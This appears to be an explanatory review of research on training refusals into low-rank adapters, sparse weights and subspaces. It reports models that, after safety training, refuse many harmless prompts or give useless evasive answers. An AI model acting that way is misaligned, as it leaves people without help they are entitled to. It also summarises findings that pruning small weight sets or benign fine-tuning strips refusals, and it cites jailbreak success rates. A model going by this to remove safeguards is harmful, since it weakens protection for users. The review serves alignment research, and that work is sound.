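# Confining a language model's values to low-rank adapters, sparse parameters and subspaces

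## What does it mean to confine a model's values to a small set of parameters?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. This later training usually changes nearly all of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), but methods that need less computation change only a small part. Researchers have begun to ask whether training on values could be confined to such a part, perhaps a small add-on, a few protected directions or a removable block.

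A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Most are weights, which are the entries of large tables of numbers called matrices. The network turns each token of input text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a series of layers, multiplying it by weight matrices along the way. The vectors produced in between are called activations, or hidden representations. Weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the network computes new activations for every token. A vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and much of the research is about which way these arrows point.

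During training, a program compares the model's output with a target and computes a gradient, which measures how the error would change with a small change to each weight. The program then adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen dataset, starting from the weights of a trained model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The total change to a weight matrix W is called its update, ΔW.

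A language model's "values" are just its lasting dispositions about what to do and what to refuse. These include declining to help build a weapon, character traits such as flattery or candour, and the goals the model pursues over a long task. Developers sometimes write down the values they are aiming for, as Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) did for Anthropic's model Claude in *Claude's Constitution*, but researchers can measure only behaviour. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defined values as "normative considerations stated or demonstrated in model responses" and found 3,307 of them in Claude's conversations. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, reduced these to four axes, which together captured only 15% of the variation. One of these axes runs from warmth to rigour, and Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic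 and most towards rigour in English and Russian.

Most experiments on confining values test very little of this variety. They measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is easy to score.

### Low-rank adapters

The commonest tool is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory and storage. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

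W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. Together, A and B are the adapter. The constant α sets the strength of the change. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-1 adapter for it has 4096 + 4096 = 8,192 trainable numbers, or 0.05% as many. A rank-16 adapter has 131,072, or 0.78%. A rank-2048 adapter is as big as the matrix, so it saves nothing. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts 3 million numbers in rank-1 adapters on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters.

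Even a rank-1 adapter can be enough for some tasks. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 for translating questions into database queries, and got 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 against 73.5% at rank 64. They did not expect such small ranks to work for every task, and thought that one in a language absent from the model's training data would probably need a much higher rank. Thinking Machines found that rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a reward for its own attempts. They explained that this kind of training supplies little information. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, at roughly one bit of feedback per attempt, supply 320,000 bits, which three million parameters can easily hold. With large datasets of worked examples, however, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and learning slowed. The size of adapter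 needed to train a model's values therefore depends on how much the model has to learn, which the word "values" does not specify.

### What a rank-1 adapter does

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the adapter adds

α(a·x)b

to the output of the matrix. The dot product a·x is one number. It is large when x points along a, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when x points the other way. The adapter can therefore only ever push the output along b. The input determines how hard it pushes, and whether forwards or backwards.

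A rank-1 LoRA is very close to a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) contrasts fixed steering, which adds the same vector at every token, with an adapter, which adds a term that varies from token to token. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies image-generating models, describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. In its comparison, adapters of the same size had no detectable advantage over fixed vectors.

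Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found much the same in a language model, even at higher rank. They trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, for tasks such as always picking the riskier of two options. They then recorded the vectors that an adapter on a single layer added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Almost all of these vectors lay along one line, although a rank-64 adapter could have added quite different vectors at different tokens. Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better, except on tasks with a secret trigger phrase, where both did poorly. Each task was built around a single concept, so the result may not carry over to richer training.

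### Few directions or few weights

An update can be small in the number of directions it uses or in the number of weights it changes. A low-rank update uses few directions but may change every weight. If a and b contain no zeros, those 8,192 trained numbers alter all 16,777,216 entries of the matrix. A sparse update changes few weights but can still have full rank, which means it uses every direction. Changing only the 4,096 diagonal entries of the same matrix, 0.02% of the total, gives an update of rank 4,096.

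Sparse but nearly full-rank updates seem to occur in practice even when training isn't designed to produce them. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning. They found that only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, but that the rank of the updates was above 99% of the maximum. This doesn't necessarily mean that training had picked out a small subnetwork for the new behaviour.

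Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models commonly store their weights in bfloat16, a coarse number format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its training in a finer format and got models that performed identically, with no sparsity. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, but the steps in reinforcement learning are too small to show up in the stored weights. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than ordinary fine-tuning on examples does. In a recount that allowed for the number format, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with mostly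 0.6% to 18.8% after fine-tuning on examples. But a weight that looks unchanged may have moved too little to register, so its apparent lack of change is weak evidence that a behaviour is stored elsewhere.

### Taking an update apart

Singular value decomposition, which comes up constantly in this work, splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. A matrix's rank is the number of pieces with nonzero strength, so a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 pieces for each matrix it modifies.

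Once an adapter is decomposed into directions and strengths, one can change the strengths and keep the directions fixed. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) did this with a trained rank-1 adapter of 2,523,136 parameters, retraining only the 196 strengths, one for each adapted matrix. Average accuracy on commonsense questions was slightly higher than the original adapter's. However, the directions came from training the full adapter first, so the skill cannot be attributed to the 196 strengths alone.

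In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fully fine-tuned a small Qwen model on instructions and found that neither "low rank" nor "full rank" describes the resulting updates well. About 97% of the possible directions were at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest one. Yet the strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared strengths), against 0.6% in a random matrix. The update therefore has a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones, which together hold most of the energy. This shape is not specific to learning values. Training on Wikipedia or Python code produced much the same shape, and so did training on human preferences after Altaf had randomly swapped half the labels so that they taught nothing. Scrambled text produced the most concentrated update.

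The other tool, projection, keeps only the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction or within a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. For example, projecting the update (3, 4) onto the direction (1, 0) gives the parallel part, (3, 0). The remainder, (0, 4), is orthogonal to that direction, meaning at right angles to it. To protect the direction (1, 0), someone can discard (3, 0) and apply only (0, 4), so that the model still learns something but does not move along the protected direction. The arithmetic is the same with thousands of dimensions, but finding out which directions to protect is harder.

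### Ways of confining a trait

Researchers have put these tools to work in four main ways:

- Put the wanted trait in a small module, for instance by training refusals into an adapter while the rest of the model stays frozen.
- Keep later training out of protected directions, so that fine-tuning for some harmless purpose does not wear down the refusals a model already has.
- Leave the weights alone and edit the activations. Representation fine-tuning, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, trains a small function that rewrites hidden representations within a chosen subspace.
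- Send an unwanted trait to a part that someone then removes. That part can be an adapter that takes up the bad behaviour during training, or a region set aside by gradient routing, which chooses for each piece of training data the parameters it may update.

One reason to confine a model's values to a small set of parameters is the hope of doing less damage to its other abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that full fine-tuning for safety unnecessarily changes the weights in many directions, some of which matter for reasoning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports a trade-off, in which LoRA preserves more of a model's other abilities but learns less of the new task. Small weight changes also don't guarantee less forgetting. In a toy experiment on images of digits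 and clothing, Shenfeld and colleagues found that measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in how much a network forgot, while the shift in its outputs on the new task explained 96%.

Another hope is that a small adapter will be easier to inspect. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions to hard problems. The adapter had under 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model, and it recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning tests. It computes one number per token for each matrix it adapts (the a·x in the formula above), which gives 448 numbers to inspect at each token. An automated check found a single clear meaning for only 22% of them, about the same rate as for ordinary neurons. Decomposing them further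 produced features, 62% of which passed the check. Attempts to steer the model with the adapter's directions were inconclusive.

The simplest hope is reversibility. Hu and colleagues pointed out that subtracting the adapter's update BA restores the original weights W. That holds for the parameters of a frozen model. If anyone trains the other weights while the adapter is attached, those weights may come to depend on it or pick up some of the trait themselves.

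### Three claims to keep apart

Papers on confinement make three claims that sound alike and need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a small update is enough to produce a trait. Researchers can show this just by training the small set of parameters and checking that the trait appears.

A stronger claim is that the trait is located only in those parameters. Testing this requires removing them, checking whether the trait disappears, and then searching for contexts that bring it back. Producing the trait with a small update is not enough evidence, because several different small updates may have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues retrained a steering vector from different random starting points on one of their tasks, the resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions. An adapter may also amplify something the model already has. Hu and colleagues found that a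 rank-4 adapter in GPT-3 amplified directions that the frozen weights already contained but did not emphasise, by a factor of about 21. Removing such an adapter stops the amplification but leaves those directions in the frozen weights.

The remaining claim is that the change in behaviour stays narrow. LoRA doesn't guarantee this, since one direction can affect the answer to every question. A worrying example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) varied the rank of the adapter in such training on Qwen2.5 models. Lower ranks produced broader misalignment, while higher ranks taught the models more specifically to write insecure code. One interpretation in the paper is that a very small adapter lacks the capacity to build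 a dedicated circuit for insecure code, so training instead amplifies a general "bad character" direction that the model already has.

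## Can refusal training be put into a small adapter?

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. It reliably makes models refuse more, but updating all the weights also tends to make them worse at mathematics, science and programming. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. Training only a small adapter is one way to try to avoid it.

### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They started from s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary Qwen model on worked solutions. That training had raised the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 16.7% to 60.4%.

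Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,000 harmful questions, in five passes. In their dataset, DirectRefusal, every question comes with the same one-line thought about not answering, followed by a refusal. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the average reasoning score fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model had any reasoning training. Training on SafeChain, a dataset with long chains of thought, lowered the average reasoning score much less, to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful.

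*SAVeR²* (2026), one of several recent attempts to remove the tax, defines it as the reasoning score before safety training minus the score afterwards. Any drop counts, whether the model has lost an ability, now stops thinking after one sentence, or refuses harmless questions. Such refusals seem to cause at least some of the tax, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary programming problems.

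The training data also matters a great deal. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rewrite the DirectRefusal examples in its own words, then trained all its weights on the result. The model's average reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 18.5% when it was trained on the original examples, but only to 48.7% when it was trained on the rewritten ones. The rewritten examples produced slightly fewer safe answers (96.3% against 99.5%). Rewriting another dataset, STAR-1, gained just 3.4 points. *ThinkSafe* (2026) similarly has the model generate its own safety data. Training every weight therefore doesn't have to ruin a model's reasoning, so an adapter has to be compared with full fine-tuning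 on good data as well as on bad.

### A rank-1 adapter for refusals

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the DirectRefusal data but changed the training method. They used three models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Two were based on Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one on Llama, with 8 billion. They gave each model a rank-1 adapter on the matrices of its MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. They trained the adapter for ten passes over the data and compared it with five passes of full fine-tuning.

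Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, and reasoning on AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and two programming tests. The adapter made all three models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to the original level. The 14B model got slightly worse at programming and the 8B model slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved slightly. The harmful requests were plain ones and did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

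They then looked for the smallest adapter that would do, using the 14B model:

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.
- **Matrices.** Adapting attention as well as the MLP brought no clear gain. Within the MLP, adapting only the up-projection, one of the two matrices that expand the vector, was about as good as adapting all three matrices, and better on programming. Adapting only the down-projection, which shrinks the vector again, was noticeably worse.
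- **Layers.** Adapting layers 17 to 32 out of 48 matched adapting all of them on AIME and GPQA and fell slightly behind on programming. Sixteen early or sixteen late layers did worse.

Full fine-tuning made far more complicated changes. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured them by stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. An update with ten equally strong directions has a stable rank of 10, and one with a single dominant direction has a stable rank near 1. Most layers of the 14B model had a stable rank between about 40 and 100, so the strongest direction accounted for only about 1% to 2.5% of the sum of squared singular values. They blame the extra directions for the damage to reasoning, but high stable rank alone doesn't prove this. Altaf found a similar long tail of weak directions after training on different material, so it may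 be a normal by-product of full fine-tuning.

### Why surplus rank could do harm

To explain the result, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a much simpler system, a single matrix that learns two linear regression tasks in turn. The first task stands for reasoning and the second for refusal, and their signal subspaces are orthogonal.

Inputs for the new task contain a strong signal in its own subspace and faint noise in every other direction. The correct output depends only on the signal, so anything the matrix outputs in response to the noise is error. Full fine-tuning can eliminate this error, but only by erasing everything the matrix did in those other directions, including the entire old task.

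A rank-r adapter can't do that, because it can change at most r directions. It first uses as many as the new task needs, since the signal is stronger than the noise. If any are left over, it spends them on erasing the strongest directions of the old task. Up to a term that vanishes as the noise becomes negligible, this gives the rule

harm to the old task ≤ C × (r − r_new) / D_old

Here r_new is the rank the new task needs, and C is the error of a matrix that always outputs zero. D_old is the intrinsic dimension of the old task, defined as the stable rank of the matrix that solves it. Losing a few directions does less damage to an ability that is spread over many. With three surplus directions, for example, the rule allows a loss of up to 19% of C when D_old is 15.5, but only 2.5% when it is 118.5. In a simulation where D_old was 1.2, no choice of rank did well on both tasks. An adapter whose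 rank is far below the new task's intrinsic dimension can't learn that task at all.

The model gives a clear reason why a low rank might protect other abilities, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the two tasks don't overlap and that full fine-tuning continues until the old task is entirely lost, whereas real models lose only part of their ability. Applying it to language models also requires reasoning to have a high intrinsic dimension, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman call plausible but did not measure.

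They did test one prediction, that an adapter should lose its advantage when the ability being protected is simpler. They trained refusals into Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions rather than to reason, and measured its ability on three short tests of language understanding. The adapter no longer gave a good trade-off. That fits the theory, but the model was also far smaller than the others, so its size could be the reason.

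### Adapters on instruction-tuned models

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already got good results on instruction-tuned models. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, they trained three such models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies. They compared an adapter with full fine-tuning on the same data, and with full fine-tuning on a mixture that added 12,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives some of their results. Attack success is the percentage of jailbreak prompts in the WildJailbreak test that got an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. MATH-500 tests mathematics and MMLU tests general knowledge.

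| Model and training | Attack success | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 71.2 | 70.43 |
| full, safety data only | 0.05 | 60.4 | 67.22 |
| full, mixed data | 16.25 | 61.4 | 68.84 |
| adapter, safety data only | 7.80 | 70.2 | 69.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 45.8 | 54.48 |
| full, safety data only | 0.05 | 32.6 | 9.34 |
| full, mixed data | 15.30 | 42.0 | 63.41 |
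| adapter, safety data only | 0.45 | 45.6 | 53.49 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.70 | 10.0 | 56.81 |
| full, safety data only | 0.00 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| full, mixed data | 29.35 | 14.4 | 55.50 |
| adapter, safety data only | 7.15 | 12.6 | 53.36 |

The Qwen comparison somewhat overstates the adapter's advantage, because the adapter also improved safety less. With the adapter, 7.80% of attacks still worked, against 0.05% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Perhaps gentler full fine-tuning that stopped at 7.80% would also have reduced capability less. The Llama result is better evidence, because the adapter came within half a percentage point of full fine-tuning on safety and the model lost almost no capability. Mistral did less well. Its MMLU score fell by 3.5 points and its open-ended conversation score by 5%, although its mathematics improved.

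Much of the drop in MMLU scores after full fine-tuning was probably due to refusals rather than lost knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but Llama scored only 9.34%. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it began with the correct letter, so a refusal counted as wrong, and they saw the fully fine-tuned models refuse harmless instructions.

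Developers find new jailbreaks after a model is in use and have to train against them. To imitate this, Mou and colleagues split the 15 types of jailbreak in their data into three groups and trained on them in three rounds, adding a new safety patch each time. Attack success on Qwen fell from 40.05% to 32.55%, then 21.70%, then 14.55%, while its MATH-500 score fell by one point. On Llama, attack success fell from 18.30% to 1.50%. Training on all the types at once was somewhat more effective, reducing attack success to 7.80% on Qwen and 0.45% on Llama. The patches were compared with full fine-tuning by a different method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. That method cut Llama's MMLU score to 44.65% but did little damage to Qwen. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas real attackers would adapt to each patch.

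### Is the adapter's update orthogonal to the rest of the model?

Mou and colleagues attribute the adapter's good behaviour to how weakly its updates align with the original weights. They used singular value decomposition to find the eight strongest input directions of each original weight matrix W and the eight strongest of its update ΔW, then took the dot product of every direction in one set with every direction in the other. The largest dot product, which would be 1 if the two sets shared a direction, was typically below 0.1 for adapters and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

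They argue that two transformations with orthogonal input directions can't interfere with each other. Any input splits into a part that only W responds to and a part that only ΔW responds to, so the model processes the first part as it did before and applies the newly trained behavior to the second.

This doesn't follow, because W also responds to inputs outside its eight strongest directions. A large weight matrix usually responds to thousands of directions, which together span most or all of the input space, so no update can be orthogonal to all of them. A value below 0.1 isn't remarkable either. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a dot product of around 0.016, and the largest of 64 such products is usually about 0.04. The adapter's directions are therefore not much further from orthogonal than random ones would be, and the striking finding is how much full fine-tuning overlaps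 with W.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman looked for the same effect with other measures and found only slightly less overlap for adapters than for full fine-tuning. They also tried to reduce the overlap directly by projecting an adapter's update away from the 64 strongest directions of W. This weakened the refusals, so they scaled up the remaining update. The trade-off improved a little on three tests and got slightly worse on the fourth. The improvement should have been larger if orthogonality were what protected reasoning.

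A simpler measurement by Mou and colleagues is more convincing. They recorded how far training moved the model's activations on harmless prompts and on jailbreaks. Adapters changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but they moved the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. This is direct evidence that the adapter acts selectively. Adapters they trained on finance and programming did more damage and overlapped more with W, a hint that safety might have its own subspace.

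### Why do the results disagree?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that adapters lose their advantage on an instruction-tuned model, but Mou and colleagues found a large advantage on several. A third result agrees with the first and makes the conflict harder to dismiss. *CLEAR* (2026), which proposes a more elaborate adapter, also tested a plain one on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 75.06% to 66.72% with the plain adapter and to 66.34% with full fine-tuning.

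| | Model | Training data | Adapter | Learning rate | Ability preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | reasoning, 7B to 14B | DirectRefusal | rank 1, MLP | 0.00005 | mostly |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | instruction-tuned, 1.5B | refusal data | rank 1, MLP | 0.00005 | no |
| Mou and colleagues | instruction-tuned, 7B to 8B | about 4,000 jailbreaks | rank 8 | 0.00001 | mostly |
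| *CLEAR*, plain adapter | instruction-tuned, 8B | 261,559 harmful and harmless prompts | rank 8, attention | 0.0003 | no |

Neither the kind of model nor its size can fully explain the different results. Instruction-tuned models appear in both sets, and *CLEAR* found the loss in a close relative of the Llama model on which Mou and colleagues succeeded.

The difference may be partly due to which abilities were tested. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used short language-understanding tasks for their small model, while Mou and colleagues tested mathematics, programming and general knowledge. An instruction-tuned model can have abilities of both high and low intrinsic dimension, so the regression theory could be consistent with both results. It is harder to reconcile with *CLEAR*, where the lost ability was mathematics.

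The amount of training looks like a better explanation for that case. *CLEAR* trained its plain adapter with a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) 30 times that of Mou and colleagues, and on about 65 times as many examples. A low rank limits the number of directions in which an adapter can change the model, but not the size of the change, so with enough training even a small adapter can presumably do as much damage as full fine-tuning. This remains a guess, because the set-ups differ in several ways.

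High learning rates may also have inflated the measured safety tax. Huang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman all used 0.00005 for full fine-tuning. That is 50 times the rate used by Mou and colleagues, who warn that too high a rate makes a model forget during full fine-tuning. The Qwen and Llama scores show that there is still a tax at the lower rate, but some of the very large losses in reasoning models may come from the high learning rate rather than from the number of weights trained.

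### Refusal is only a small part of a model's values

All of these experiments test only refusal, so they are no evidence that a rank-1 adapter could teach a model other values, such as how to weigh honesty against kindness. Refusal may be unusually easy to add. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals in their reasoning model, and they suggest that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has.

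A high refusal score can also hide poor judgement. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7B reasoning model after two kinds of safety training. Both versions responded safely to every directly stated harmful request, but they also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts from XSTest, which includes innocent questions with alarming wording. Before the training, the model refused only 1.6%. Its refusals were less reliable when it had to infer a harmful aim from fragments in a long text. It had apparently learned to react to openly harmful requests more than to avoid helping with harm.

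### Adapters with a gate

One response to needless refusals is to switch the adapter on only when a prompt looks dangerous. *CLEAR* adds a gate, a small network that reads the model's activations from three layers and gives each prompt a risk score g between 0 and 1. The adapted matrix then computes

h′ = (W + gΔW)h

where h is the input to the matrix. At g = 0 the model behaves exactly as it did originally, and at g = 1 the adapter acts at full strength. An adapter without a gate also reacts more to some inputs than to others, but it learns this only indirectly. The gate learns from prompts labelled as safe or unsafe, and an extra penalty applies whenever an unsafe prompt doesn't score clearly higher than a safe one. The adapter's own training uses only the unsafe prompts, paired with safe replies.

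On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this cut attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 32.25% to 0.50%. The GSM8K score fell only to 73.46%, so the gate avoided most of the plain adapter's loss. But the MMLU score fell from 66.76% to 63.62%, slightly lower than with the plain adapter. On Gemma-2-2B, the gated model refused 9.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, more than twice as many as with the plain adapter.

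The gate also becomes a target for attackers, because if it gives a harmful prompt a low score, the model answers almost as though it had no safety adapter. The gate computes the score once, before the model begins to answer, so the score can't change if the answer turns dangerous. In tests on Qwen2.5 models, the gate separated safe from unsafe prompts much better at 7 billion parameters than at half a billion. The method may therefore work better on larger models, though *CLEAR* tested none above 8 billion.

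### Adapters that start from interpretable features

An ordinary adapter starts from random numbers, and its directions are hard to interpret. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAILS, a method meant to give the adapter a more informative start. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features chosen from thousands. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations and ideally has one meaning.

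They ran the model on safe and unsafe responses and picked out the features whose average strength differed most between the two, including some with labels such as "Data privacy and user consent". They condensed the corresponding directions into a small set and used it as the starting value of B, the matrix that determines the directions in which an adapter can change the output. Training then proceeded as usual.

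The experiments used base models, which have had no instruction or safety training. On Gemma-2-9B, the share of safe answers rose from 57.6% to 99.6%, compared with 92.4% for an ordinary adapter of the same rank and 92.2% for full fine-tuning. The model also scored higher on general ability tests than it did with either alternative. The adapter's starting point evidently matters, at least for base models.

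Rank 1 was not enough here. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, 86.2% of answers were safe at rank 1 and 96.8% at rank 16. This needn't contradict Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results. Wang and colleagues adapted one matrix in each of only four layers, so their rank-1 adapter had four directions in total. The smallest adapter that worked well for Xue and Mirzasoleiman had sixteen. A base model may also have more to learn about refusing.

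Some answers are safe only because they are useless. When asked how to smuggle drugs across a border, the trained model asked about the user's favourite superhero, then apologised and said it didn't understand. The paper lists changing the subject as one of the model's refusal patterns.

Starting the adapter from interpretable directions also doesn't guarantee that it stays interpretable. During training, the directions rotated by 41 to 54 degrees on average, so their original labels may no longer describe them. Adding a penalty limited the rotation to 10–13 degrees, but on Gemma-2-2B it lowered the share of safe answers from 96.8% to 95.2%.

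## Does safety occupy its own region of a model's weights?

A rank-1 adapter can make a model refuse harmful requests, but this doesn't show that refusal is a small, separate component that developers could find in any safe model and protect. Researchers have looked for such a component among individual weights, whole layers and subspaces. Early results were encouraging, but most later ones have not been.

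### The case for a safety region

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for localisation in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. Refusing a request takes general ability as well as caution, because a model has to understand the request first, so they looked for parts of the models that matter for refusing and for little else.

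They scored every weight twice, once by how much the model's refusals depended on it and once by how much its answers to ordinary instructions did. They used the term safety-critical "neurons" for weights that ranked high on the first score but not the second, although a neuron usually means a whole row or column of a matrix. They separated ranks, the rank-1 pieces of each matrix, in a similar way, by taking the part of the refusal directions orthogonal to the directions used for ordinary answers.

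The isolated parts were small, about 3% of the weights or 2.5% of the ranks (fewer than 100 out of 4,096). Without them, the attack success rate rose from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six tests of general ability stayed above 50%, down from 58%. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, so a fall to 50% would erase more than a third of the model's margin over chance. The evidence for ranks is cleaner, since in one example 71% of plain harmful requests succeeded while accuracy stayed at 58%. However, Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, so some of the replies they counted may have been useless.

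The separation step was necessary because the components that mattered most for safety were also essential to the model's other abilities. Disabling the top-scoring safety weights without first excluding those used for ordinary answers reduced accuracy to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. Disabling only the most important safety rank reduced it to 38%.

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the isolated weights would preserve refusals during later training, as it should if refusals depended only on those weights. They fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary instructions, which can erode refusals even when the data is harmless. After 100 examples, 94% of harmful requests succeeded. The figure was still 94% when they froze the 48% of weights most important for safety, and 89% when they froze 67%. Freezing helped noticeably only when they trained on ten examples. Fine-tuning can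 therefore remove a model's refusals without changing the weights they depended on. Wei and colleagues suggest that it may create new routes around the old safety mechanism.

### Testing candidate safety subspaces

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took their candidate subspaces from the models' own training. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the aligned version, which its developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They decomposed the difference and put its k strongest output directions into the columns of a matrix U. The projection onto the candidate subspace is then

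P = UUᵀ

Alignment training changes much more than safety, so the researchers repeated the tests on base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers from BeaverTails.

They next trained each model on one of three datasets: 20,000 mathematics problems, 4,000 harmful questions with unsafe answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful data. Each run produced an update Δ, which they split into two parts:

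parallel part = PΔ

orthogonal part = (I − P)Δ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δ unchanged. They added only one of the two parts to the model, then measured its math ability on GSM8K and its harmfulness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. As controls, they used two kinds of random subspace, one built from randomly chosen directions in the alignment update and the other from a random matrix.

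Their first measure, the energy-kept ratio, is the share of an update that lies inside the subspace:

E = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Harmful updates did not have an unusually large share of their energy in the leading alignment directions, although they should have if harmful training worked mainly by undoing alignment. The ratio grew in proportion to k for both useful and harmful updates, and was the same in the random subspaces.

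The leading directions did have a larger effect on behaviour. The table shows how much of the full update's effect remained when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part in a quarter of the directions. The percentages are calculated from their scores, and the random column uses the subspace from a random matrix. For example, full training raised the smallest Qwen model's GSM8K accuracy from 47% to 61%, and the part in the leading quarter alone raised it to 53%, or 43% of the gain.

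| Model | Mathematics gain, leading | Mathematics gain, random | Rise in harmfulness, leading | Rise in harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

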